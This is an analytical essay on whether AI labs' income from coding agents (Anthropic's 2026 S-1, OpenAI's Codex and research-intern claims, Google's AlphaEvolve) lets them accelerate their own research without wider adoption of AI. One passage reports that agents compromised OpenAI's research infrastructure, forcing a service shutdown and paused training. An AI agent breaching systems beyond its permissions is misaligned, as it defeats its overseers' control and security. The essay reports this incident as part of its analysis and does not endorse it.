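# The overlap between AI's paying software customers and the automation of AI research

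## What the overlap argument claims

Large language models are computer programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and code and can then produce both. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable ones, called frontier models. These companies, or labs, sell access to their models and also use them in their own research. They sell and use coding agents, which are AI systems that read, write, run and test code over many steps toward a goal that a person has set. Software companies pay for coding agents because programmers' time is expensive. The labs use the same agents on their own code because building an AI model requires writing a great deal of software.

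The overlap argument is that the skills software customers pay for are largely the skills that speed up a lab's own AI research. If so, a lab's income and the pace of its research can rise together while hospitals, schools and most offices have barely started to use AI. Mark Sullivan made a version of this argument in Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* (2026). He wrote that coding tools earn money from companies that already spend heavily on software, and that the labs also believe good enough agents could improve the code that goes into the models themselves. He also gave a technical reason to expect models to become good at code in particular. A program has a definite, measurable result, so researchers can tell right answers from wrong ones and train on the difference, which is rarely possible with ordinary prose.

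A November 2025 forum post, *AI hasn't seen widespread adoption*, argues that the labs deliberately pass up profitable workplace products, such as a serious integration with Microsoft's office programs, to concentrate on automating research. Under the overlap argument, they give up nothing, because the product that earns them money is also the research tool.

### The slow-diffusion view

The argument challenges a common reason for expecting AI to develop at a manageable pace. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as "normal" in the way electricity and the internet were, transforming the world over decades. It distinguishes four processes that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products.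 Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the technology's spread through firms and sectors, including the changes they need to make to their work before they benefit. Narayanan's slides on the paper for a World Bank conference apply these distinctions to software: first comes the language model, then an AI code editor, then individuals making simple apps with it, and finally people adapting to highly personal software.

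Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and some of them come from safety. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect the disease early. Other limits come from organisations. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise factory productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to learn what works sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

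None of this depends on AI research stalling. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly.

A lab seems to depend on this slow process because it needs revenue. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on AI that improves AI, argues that investors and reserves can cover a lab's losses for a while, but over a longer period the lab has to justify the cost of training, and selling models for real-world use is one of the main ways to do it. A lab also commits to computing power before it knows what it will earn. The essay includes a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a lab will go bankrupt if it buys a very large amount expecting revenue to grow tenfold in a year and revenue grows only fivefold. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the companies were reluctantly coming to a similar conclusion,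 that success might require the hard work of building products and getting people to use them.

If so, the pace at which ordinary organisations absorb AI limits the pace of AI development. That would reassure anyone worried about the scenario in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), in which automated research compresses years of advances into months or less and capabilities grow "far beyond what society can keep up with".

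Slow adoption of AI would limit a lab's revenue less if a small group of customers bought heavily. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion a year to pay for its next model. It can collect $100 from each of 100 million people, most of whom must first find a reason to change their habits, or $10 million from each of 1,000 companies. Usage-based revenue, which comes from customers who pay for the amount of model output they use, suits the second approach better than a fixed subscription does, because a company that runs more agents pays more without anyone new signing up. Software firms are plausible heavy buyers. Even Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software engineering as a profession with exceptionally rapid adoption, in a sector with very few regulatory barriers.

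Someone can therefore accept both the overlap argument and nearly all of the slow-diffusion view. The dispute is over whether slow adoption in the wider economy holds back the labs.

### The argument in four steps

1. Software work is the largest paid use of frontier models.
2. The skill that customers buy for software work also does a large part of a lab's own research work.
3. Income from those customers buys computing power and staff, which the lab uses to raise the skill further.
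4. A lab's income and the speed of its research can therefore both grow without adoption in most other sectors.

A breakdown of a lab's income by use would test the claim about software's share. The claim fails if most of the money comes from consumer subscriptions, advertising or general office work. The breakdown has to go by what customers do with the model rather than by their industry, because a software company that pays for a model to answer support emails is not buying coding skill.

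The claim that customers and researchers need the same skill could be wrong in several ways. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from the assumption that AI research consists substantially of work such as optimising complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building interfaces, and that much of this work is software engineering. That assumption would be wrong if coding were a small part of the job, or if the coding that labs need differed greatly from the coding that customers buy. Skill at fixing a payroll system, for example, might carry over only partly to keeping thousands of chips synchronised during a training run. Coding might also be a large part of the job without determining how fast research proceeds. Narayanan and Kapoor describe knowledge work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which people decide what to make, make it, and then check the result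 and answer for it. Coding agents reduce the work of the middle step. If AI research has the same structure, a lab could automate nearly all of its programming and its researchers could still be as busy as before deciding what to make and checking and answering for the results.

Whether income raises the skill further depends on where the money goes. A lab has to divide its computing power between serving customers and doing research. If each extra dollar of sales costs almost a dollar in chips to serve, growth in sales leaves little for research. This step of the argument would also fail if extra research spending bought steadily smaller improvements, or if investors would have supplied the same money without the sales. That last possibility is hard to rule out from a lab's accounts alone, since investors fund labs partly because of their sales.

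The conclusion is only that the lab can grow without other sectors adopting AI, so it could still be true if they adopt AI during the same years. It would be wrong if the lab's growth depended on their adoption. Software companies might reach the limit of what they will spend before the lab can afford its next generation of models. The lab might also need data from other kinds of work, since deployment is a source of data for improving models, as *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* raises a deeper objection. It argues that research requires long-term planning, research taste and the ability to operate a computer over long stretches, so by the time AI can do much of it, AI will already have taken over many other remote jobs and spread widely through the economy. If so, a lab could not greatly speed up its research while other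 sectors stood still.

### What AI research consists of

Both the claim about shared skill and the objections to it depend on what AI researchers do all day. For this discussion, their work can be divided into four parts, all of which appear in one small project. Suppose a team at a lab wants to know whether a new mix of practice problems would make its model better at mathematics.

Someone has to write the program that assembles the mix and feeds it to the model, and fix it when it breaks. This is writing code and infrastructure. Someone then has to launch the test, watch for failing machines, restart the run from the last good point and record the scores. This is running a specified experiment, because the team has already decided what to do and the task is to carry it out properly. Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and judging what the results mean. The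 team used it to pick this idea over twenty others, and will use it again when the mix helps a small model slightly and it has to decide whether that justifies a far more expensive test on a large one. The test also occupies chips, perhaps for a week, and no other test can use them in that time. Experiment compute is the computing power a lab spends on trying out ideas rather than serving customers.

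Experiment compute is a resource, while the other three are kinds of work. A better coding agent may waste less compute, but the lab mostly has to buy it, which is why the argument includes income.

Researchers who study the automation of AI research divide the work a little differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It puts both writing code and making datasets under design, so its stages mix work that coding agents do well with work that calls for taste. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has six categories and more than sixty tasks. It is named after O\*NET, a list of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. Epoch AI split the tasks that need taste into especially small pieces because people disagree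 about them; one example is deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe. The group also warns that future AI systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like the way people do research now, which any list of today's human tasks, including the four-part one, would miss.

### Measures of income and speed

Labs often report run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one quarter's revenue times four. When a company is growing quickly, this figure is well above what it earned over the past year. A lab with successive quarters of $0.4 billion, $0.5 billion, $0.6 billion and $1 billion has a run-rate of $4 billion but earned $2.5 billion in the year. Run-rate is a fair guide to the coming year's revenue only if customers keep spending at the latest rate, and usage-based customers can cut back at any time.

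Claims about the speed of research need more care, because three different quantities go by similar names.

Coding uplift is how many times faster a person produces code with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it, across all their work, including coding. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, defines a researcher uplift of N as being as useful as having every researcher work N times faster at all activities. He distinguishes this from having N times as many researchers, which usually helps less because some tasks must be done one after another. Overall research speed-up is how many times faster the lab's AI progress becomes, accounting for both labour and computing power.

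Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code. With AI she writes the same code in five hours, a coding uplift of 4. If her other work takes as long as before, she finishes the old week's work in 25 hours, a researcher uplift of 1.6. Even if AI made her coding a hundred times faster, so that it took 12 minutes, her uplift would be just under 2, because the other 20 hours would remain. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues apply it to AI progress as a whole. They argue that if many bottlenecks prove hard to remove, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI speeds up the total only a little. The lab may gain less than she does. If its chips were already busy, she and her colleagues finish their programs sooner but wait longer to run them.

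The example assumes that she needs code and everything else in fixed proportion. She might instead use plentiful code in place of other effort, for instance by building five versions of an experiment rather than thinking hard about which one to build. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Kwa illustrates the extremes with pairs of shoes and with butter and margarine. A second left shoe is almost useless without a right one, so the elasticity is near zero and the scarcer input sets the limit. Butter and margarine replace each other easily, so more of either will do. The same question applies to the lab, where the inputs are labour and experiment compute.

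## Who pays Anthropic: the October 2026 prospectus

Anthropic is a good first test of the claim that software work is the largest paid use of frontier models, because it sells mainly to businesses and has had to disclose its finances. An American company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, setting out its income, costs and risks, before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October. The company amended it at least three times before its shares began trading in November, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

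### Revenue and how customers pay it

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The first version of the filing covered results only through June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. An amendment on 2 November put it at $16,956 million, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion. Revenue for the nine months was $33.2 billion, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025.

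Sacra also estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters to September was about $35 billion, less than half as much.

Anthropic's accounts divide revenue into usage-based revenue and subscriptions, which came to $13.1 billion and $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 80% and 20%. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article about the filing on a Chinese financial news site, gives the most detailed account of that split. The subscription figure combines payments from individuals on the Claude Pro and Claude Max plans, which cost between $20 and $200 a month, with the fixed fees that companies pay for their staff. Individual subscribers therefore account for less than a fifth of revenue, and possibly much less.

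The 80% of revenue that is billed by usage is not a measure of software work, because it includes companies that build Claude into their own products, such as a retailer with a customer service bot, and excludes programmers who subscribe to a Max plan to write code. In April, Anthropic also changed the price of Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, to $20 per user per month plus a charge for the computing each user consumed, according to Longport's *Demand Surges, Computing Power Strained! Anthropic Adjusts Claude Enterprise Pricing*, which relays reporting by The Information. Work that a company had covered with a flat fee would now count as usage, so some of the growth in usage-based revenue may come from the change in billing. Even so, the usage-based share fell from 83% in 2025 to 79% in the first nine months of 2026, so revenue from fixed plans must have grown faster.

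About 48% of first-half revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. These companies let their cloud customers buy Claude through existing accounts, which removes one delay in adopting a new technology. But banks and software firms can both buy this way, so the 48% is not evidence of what customers use Claude for.

### A few thousand large buyers

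At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 for Anthropic over the previous twelve months. More than 1,900 of them had passed $1 million, and about 250 had passed $10 million. A year earlier, 950 had reached $100,000, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Nearly all of the customers are organisations, though the count also includes "prosumers", Anthropic's word for individuals who buy AI tools for professional work.

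Sacra estimates that these 11,900 customers contributed $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers contributed the rest. Some 10,000 of the large customers paid less than $1 million each, or less than $10 billion together, so the remaining 1,900 must have paid at least $16 billion, about 46% of the year's revenue. A lab can evidently collect tens of billions of dollars from a few thousand buyers, as the overlap argument requires.

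The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, though no single customer exceeded 10%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter. If the five were the same throughout, their share was about 29% in the first half, so Anthropic was becoming less dependent on them as it grew.

Existing customers also drove much of the growth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year ago now pay about nine times as much in total. If that ratio applied to all of the $1.4 billion that Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2025, existing customers would account for $12.4 billion, almost three quarters of revenue a year later. The true figure is lower because the ratio excludes Pro and Max subscribers. Growth from existing customers fits the pattern expected of usage-based revenue.

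Some customer figures suggest a broader base. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). Few of them are software companies. But Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter, and banks and airlines employ programmers too. The figures aren't broken down by use, so a bank's bill could be for coding, answering customers, or both.

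This income can also disappear quickly. Fried notes that many customers who pay by usage make no multiyear commitment. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue it had not yet earned at the end of September, less than its revenue for the third quarter alone. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mowshowitz thinks the main problem was that Anthropic's models did poorly for a time compared with rivals' models, and he mentions a claim that demand is seasonal.

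His explanation is consistent with the finding in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) that more than 80% of current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Part of that revenue moves to new models automatically when Anthropic retires old ones. But if buyers do follow the best model from one release to the next, Anthropic has to keep improving its models just to maintain its revenue. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan built around "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

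A smaller part of the revenue is doubtful evidence of demand. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this came from distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions in order to train another model on the answers. A rival that copies Claude's coding ability this way pays for coding output that it doesn't need for any software project.

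### What people who code spend

According to the filing, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or somewhat under $1,500 a month.

The 5% are individual people with accounts rather than customers, which are mostly whole organisations. Claude Enterprise's prices confirm this. Sacra lists a minimum of 20 seats at $20 each for organisations that sign up online, so even the smallest would pay $400 a month before anyone used the model, and no group of them could average less than $75. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, also gives the $75 as an average for users.

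At these rates, one of the heaviest coding users brings in up to $18,000 a year, while a colleague who doesn't code brings in at most $900. An employer could become one of Anthropic's $100,000 customers with six of these heavy coding users, but would need at least 112 employees who don't code. A lab could therefore earn a great deal from software teams while most employees in the same companies barely use AI.

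The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because it sets the top 5% of coding users against the average non-coding user. The summary above the 华尔街见闻 article drops that qualification and says Claude Code users in general spend 20 times as much as ordinary users, which the filing's figures don't support. If the top 5% of coding users spent 20 times the non-coding average and the other 95% spent nothing, the average coding user would spend 5% of 20 times the non-coding average, which equals that average. The two figures therefore guarantee only that the average coding user spends at least as much as the average non-coding user.

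The real gap is almost certainly larger, because the other 95% do spend something. If they spend as much as their non-coding colleagues, the average coding user spends 1.95 times the non-coding average. Coding users would then account for about half of the bill in an organisation where a third of users code, and about two thirds where half do. Anthropic's published comparison does not include the proportion of Enterprise users who code or what the typical one spends, so it cannot be converted into a share of revenue.

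### An estimate of coding's share

Anthropic does not report how much of its revenue comes from coding. Its revenue note separates only usage-based and subscription revenue, and none of the detailed accounts of the filing gives a coding share. An estimate has to start from older figures for Claude Code alone.

Claude Code's run-rate revenue was $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) also gives the later figure. Anthropic's total run-rate revenue was $14 billion in February, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*. Claude Code therefore supplied about 18% of the total, assuming that the company calculated both figures in the same way. That is uncertain, because Anthropic would have had to decide how much of a $100 Max subscription to credit to Claude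 Code when the subscriber also uses Claude for other purposes.

The $2.5 billion figure dates from February, and Anthropic has grown quickly since then. PitchBook was still using it in June, adding only that the number was growing. Third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion a year, $53.8 billion more than the February run-rate. Coding's share now depends on how much of that increase came from Claude Code, and the table shows four possibilities.

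| Claude Code's part in growth since February | Its revenue, at a yearly rate | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 18%, so that its share stayed the same | $12.1 billion | 18% |
| 30%, as over the winter | $18.6 billion | 27% |
| Half | $29.4 billion | 43% |
| All | $56.3 billion | 83% |

The 30% comes from dividing two of the earlier figures: the $1.5 billion Claude Code added between November and February, and the $5 billion rise in the company's total from the end of December. It is probably a little too high, since Claude Code's gain covers about a month more.

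Two things suggest a figure above 18%. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, a PitchBook analyst calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst of revenue growth. The April change in Enterprise pricing also raised the bills of heavy users, and the heaviest include people who code. The last row is only an upper limit, since it would be correct only if no other part of the business, including cloud sales, chat subscriptions and office products, had grown since February.

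AI Tool Briefing puts Claude Code's share of revenue much higher, at 50% to 60% in the spring, but does not identify its source. To reach half of a $47 billion run-rate, Claude Code would have had to grow more than ninefold from its February level and supply almost two thirds of all the company's growth. That is possible but needs better evidence. The figure may also come from a misreading of other figures. PitchBook's note reports that Claude Code has 54% of the enterprise coding market, which is a different measure from its share of Anthropic's revenue. The analyst in the Morningstar interview attributes more than half of revenue to Claude Code and enterprise customers combined.

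Anthropic also earns coding revenue outside Claude Code, from companies that build coding tools on Claude and pay by usage. A generous estimate would assume that all five of the largest customers are such companies and that none of their spending went through Claude Code. That would add 21% of third-quarter revenue to the coding total. But some Claude Code revenue comes from people who use it for documents and data analysis, not software work.

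Coding therefore plausibly accounts for between just under a fifth and a little under two thirds of revenue. The lower figure holds Claude Code at its February share and excludes all other coding revenue. The higher figure credits Claude Code with half of the revenue growth since February and includes all revenue from the five largest customers.

Across most of that range, coding would probably be the largest single use, because the remaining revenue is divided among customer service, research, writing, legal work and other uses. At the bottom of the range, ordinary chat could rival it if few subscribers code, since subscriptions bring in 21% of revenue. Software work is therefore likely to be Anthropic's largest source of revenue, but its accounts don't prove this.

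The dollar amount may matter more to the overlap argument than the percentage. Even 18% is about $12 billion a year, more than two and a half times what the whole company earned in 2025.

### Claude Cowork and office work

Anthropic can also sell agents at scale for work other than coding. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, reads files, operates applications and carries out multi-step tasks without showing the user any code. Anthropic released an early version in January 2026 and reports in the filing that Cowork's adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". In September it began merging Cowork with the ordinary Claude chat application, so that users can ask a simple question and then hand over a longer task in the same conversation.

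This is evidence that demand is spreading beyond programmers, but the comparison favors Cowork because Anthropic had many more existing customers to try it. Claude Code came out in February 2025, in a half-year when Anthropic earned $1.2 billion, while Cowork came out just after the company's run-rate had reached $9 billion. Adoption also doesn't measure spending. Claude Code took about nine months to reach a run-rate of $1 billion. If Cowork had matched that pace, it would have supplied a little over 1% of Anthropic's $80 billion run-rate in October 2026, nine months after its release. If it had earned five times as much, it would still have supplied only about 6%.

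Spending by Enterprise users who don't code supports the same conclusion. In the third quarter, at least five months after Cowork's release, it still averaged less than $75 a month per user. Deloitte, the consulting and accounting firm, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. If all of them used it at $75 a month, Deloitte would pay about $423 million a year. That is about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and about 23,500 of the heaviest coding users would bring in as much.

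Office agents could become far more expensive to run as people trust them with longer tasks, as coding agents did. Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* treats Claude Code and Cowork as the same kind of product, a general agent that customers will pay serious money for. If he is right, much of what makes Claude good at coding also makes it good at office work, since Cowork also works by running code, out of the user's sight. A lab selling Cowork to accountants would then still earn money from the skill it needs for research. But it would also depend on accountants changing how they work, a slow process that the overlap argument says labs can avoid.

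Anthropic's sales plan reflects some of this dependence. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of the filing, the company credits much of Claude's spread so far to software developers and other individual professionals who tried it and then pressed their employers to buy it. It describes developers as especially useful allies because colleagues trust their judgement of technical tools, and it regards developers' trust as the basis for reaching other employees. It also warns that competitors with stronger consumer products could win over the individuals who start adoption within companies. Anthropic is therefore counting on programmers to bring in other employees, and programmers may already supply the largest part of its income.

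## OpenAI and Google: labs with other large sources of income

Anthropic might be a special case, because it sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI grew large through ChatGPT, which has more than a billion users, most of whom do not pay. Google pays for its AI research largely with income from advertising and cloud computing. If coding is the most lucrative use of frontier models in general, a growing share of OpenAI's income should come from it. If a lab needs coding customers to speed up its research, Google should have trouble speeding up its own.

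### How OpenAI's income changed in 2026

OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second, and it ended September with a run-rate of about $50 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. OpenAI is a private company, so these figures come from an investor call and documents that reporters saw rather than a public filing. They also somewhat understate OpenAI's size relative to Anthropic, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

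OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that business revenue had doubled since the second quarter, that consumer revenue had grown by 20%, and that each now made up about half of the total, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In April, the company's chief revenue officer had put the business share at just over 40% and expected it to reach half by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI says enterprise revenue has crossed 40% of total sales* (Drecksler, 2026). These statements and the quarterly totals in Sacra's *OpenAI* allow a rough reconstruction of the year's revenue.

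| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | From businesses | From consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $5.7 billion | about $2.3 billion | about $3.4 billion |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | about $2.5 billion | about $4.2 billion |
| July to September | $10 billion | about $5 billion | about $5 billion |

The first row uses the 40% share from April. The second is calculated from Friar's growth rates, and its two parts add up to the $6.7 billion that OpenAI earned. The business share in the second row is about 37%, and rounding in "doubled" and "half" could explain why it is slightly lower than April's. On either figure, the mix hardly changed in the first half of the year, then shifted sharply toward businesses over the summer, when they supplied about three quarters of the growth.

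Besides coding revenue, OpenAI's business revenue includes money from companies that pay for ordinary ChatGPT accounts, from developers who build its text and image models into their own software, and from Dots, its agent platform for companies. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Friar said coding and cybersecurity products were driving the growth and were beginning to bring assistants like Dots into companies.

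There are few estimates of revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge*, its run-rate revenue was about $1 billion in January, when OpenAI's total was a little over $20 billion. Codex therefore supplied about 5% of OpenAI's revenue, while Claude Code supplied about 18% of Anthropic's. By April, Codex had passed 3 million users. Drecksler writes that it had almost none at the start of the quarter, which is hard to reconcile with $1 billion of run-rate revenue in January. The headline of The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* credits Codex with boosting that quarter's sales.

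Reports on the third quarter don't list Codex's revenue separately. Codex would have had to grow tenfold since January to bring in a fifth of OpenAI's September run-rate. Even if every business customer paid only for coding, coding could not make up much more than half of OpenAI's revenue unless many individuals subscribe to ChatGPT mainly to write code. Coding's share is therefore probably rising but still smaller than at Anthropic.

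### Why OpenAI put more effort into coding

OpenAI's consumer business was growing. It gained about 22 million paying users in the third quarter and had close to 100 million, 孙 reports, and advertising in ChatGPT reached a run-rate of $1 billion within 200 days of its launch. But consumer revenue, excluding advertising, works out to only roughly $17 a month per subscriber. OpenAI would need more than eighty subscribers to match one of Anthropic's heaviest Enterprise coding users, who spend somewhat under $1,500 a month. It also has more than a billion free users to serve.

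孙 reports that OpenAI has put more resources into Codex and given up some other projects, including a video app. OpenAI also faced pressure from Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue overtook OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter. On 4 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model for coding, operating computers and professional work. Less than four weeks later it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Astra on a test of complex software engineering at about a fifth of the cost per task. By November OpenAI was promoting Codex to win business customers from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026).

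Friar also attributed OpenAI's late growth in business sales to its contract with Microsoft's Azure cloud, a reason that has little to do with coding. She said Anthropic's success had taught her the value of selling through several cloud providers. Some of the summer's growth may also come from price cuts, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists with new models and agents as causes of the rebound.

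OpenAI's move toward coding supports the view that the overlap argument applies generally, though less strongly than an independent discovery would, because OpenAI had watched Anthropic grow and followed it into the same market. OpenAI did find buyers quickly, which suggests that the demand was not specific to Anthropic's product.

OpenAI's accounts are weaker evidence that customers pay for the research. It spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its customers together covered less than half of its spending. Business customers covered about a quarter of the spending, and an unknown part of that share came from coding customers. Investors paid for most of the rest, and they had just put in the first $11 billion of a new funding round. A lab with investors this willing can expand its research well beyond what its coding income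 would support, at least for a while.

### The automated research intern

OpenAI set its targets for automating research before its income had shifted. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

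On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's research staff use coding agents. In mid-August, the median member of the research organisation used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and a tenth of members used more than $7,000. At 21 working days a month, $600 a day comes to $12,600, more than eight times what Anthropic's heaviest Enterprise coding users spend. The researchers do not pay those prices themselves, which must encourage them to use more.

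OpenAI also calculated that its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The ratio counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a mistaken approach adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours solving the problem.

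OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use into the six categories of Epoch AI's task list. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. Agents also took over much of the troubleshooting that colleagues used to do for one another. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, and attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. So the skill that OpenAI sells in Codex carries over to writing research code and running experiments that someone has already specified, but there is little sign yet that agents are taking over research taste.

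People remain closely involved even in the work that agents do well. Over the six months before the announcement, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for tasks of a few days, which its definition of an intern also covers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

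It is also unclear how much faster the research goes. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. The company expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up.

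Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result. The complaint is fair, though the announcement includes several admissions that a company trying only to impress would have left out. By September, OpenAI had delivered a set of heavily used coding agents that could complete many bounded research tasks with supervision. That meets its own definition of an automated research intern if one accepts its unpublished data on the longest tasks. An automated researcher would need to do more of the choosing and judging, and OpenAI says only that it is making strong progress toward its 2028 target for one.

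Security problems slowed some of this research during the summer, regardless of OpenAI's income. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra-class models to more secure systems, and the chips allocated to those models in the training it analysed fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of the work to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

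### How AlphaEvolve works

Google offers a clearer test of whether a lab needs coding customers, because it automated part of its own AI engineering before it had a product of that kind to sell. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, built AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better versions of a program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop that imitates natural selection, in which a language model introduces variations and an automatic scorer determines which survive.

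Suppose an engineer wants to speed up a kernel, a small program that repeats one calculation many times on a chip. She gives AlphaEvolve her current kernel, marks the lines it may change, and writes an evaluator that runs any version, checks that its answers are correct and times it. Her version takes 100 milliseconds. AlphaEvolve puts it into a prompt for Gemini, Google's language model, which writes ten altered versions. Four give wrong answers and five are slower, but one takes 97 milliseconds. AlphaEvolve stores the programs with their scores, builds the next prompt from the better ones, and repeats the cycle, perhaps thousands of times. The engineer doesn't need to know beforehand which changes will help, but she needs a score that a computer can calculate.

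Google DeepMind had already used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training when it announced the system in May 2025. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, the kind of arithmetic that makes up much of the work of training a language model. The multiplication ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

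The gap between the two percentages follows from Amdahl's law. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so for the whole run to shrink by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5%. On a three-month training run, the 1% saving is about a day, which is a great deal of computing power but a very small acceleration.

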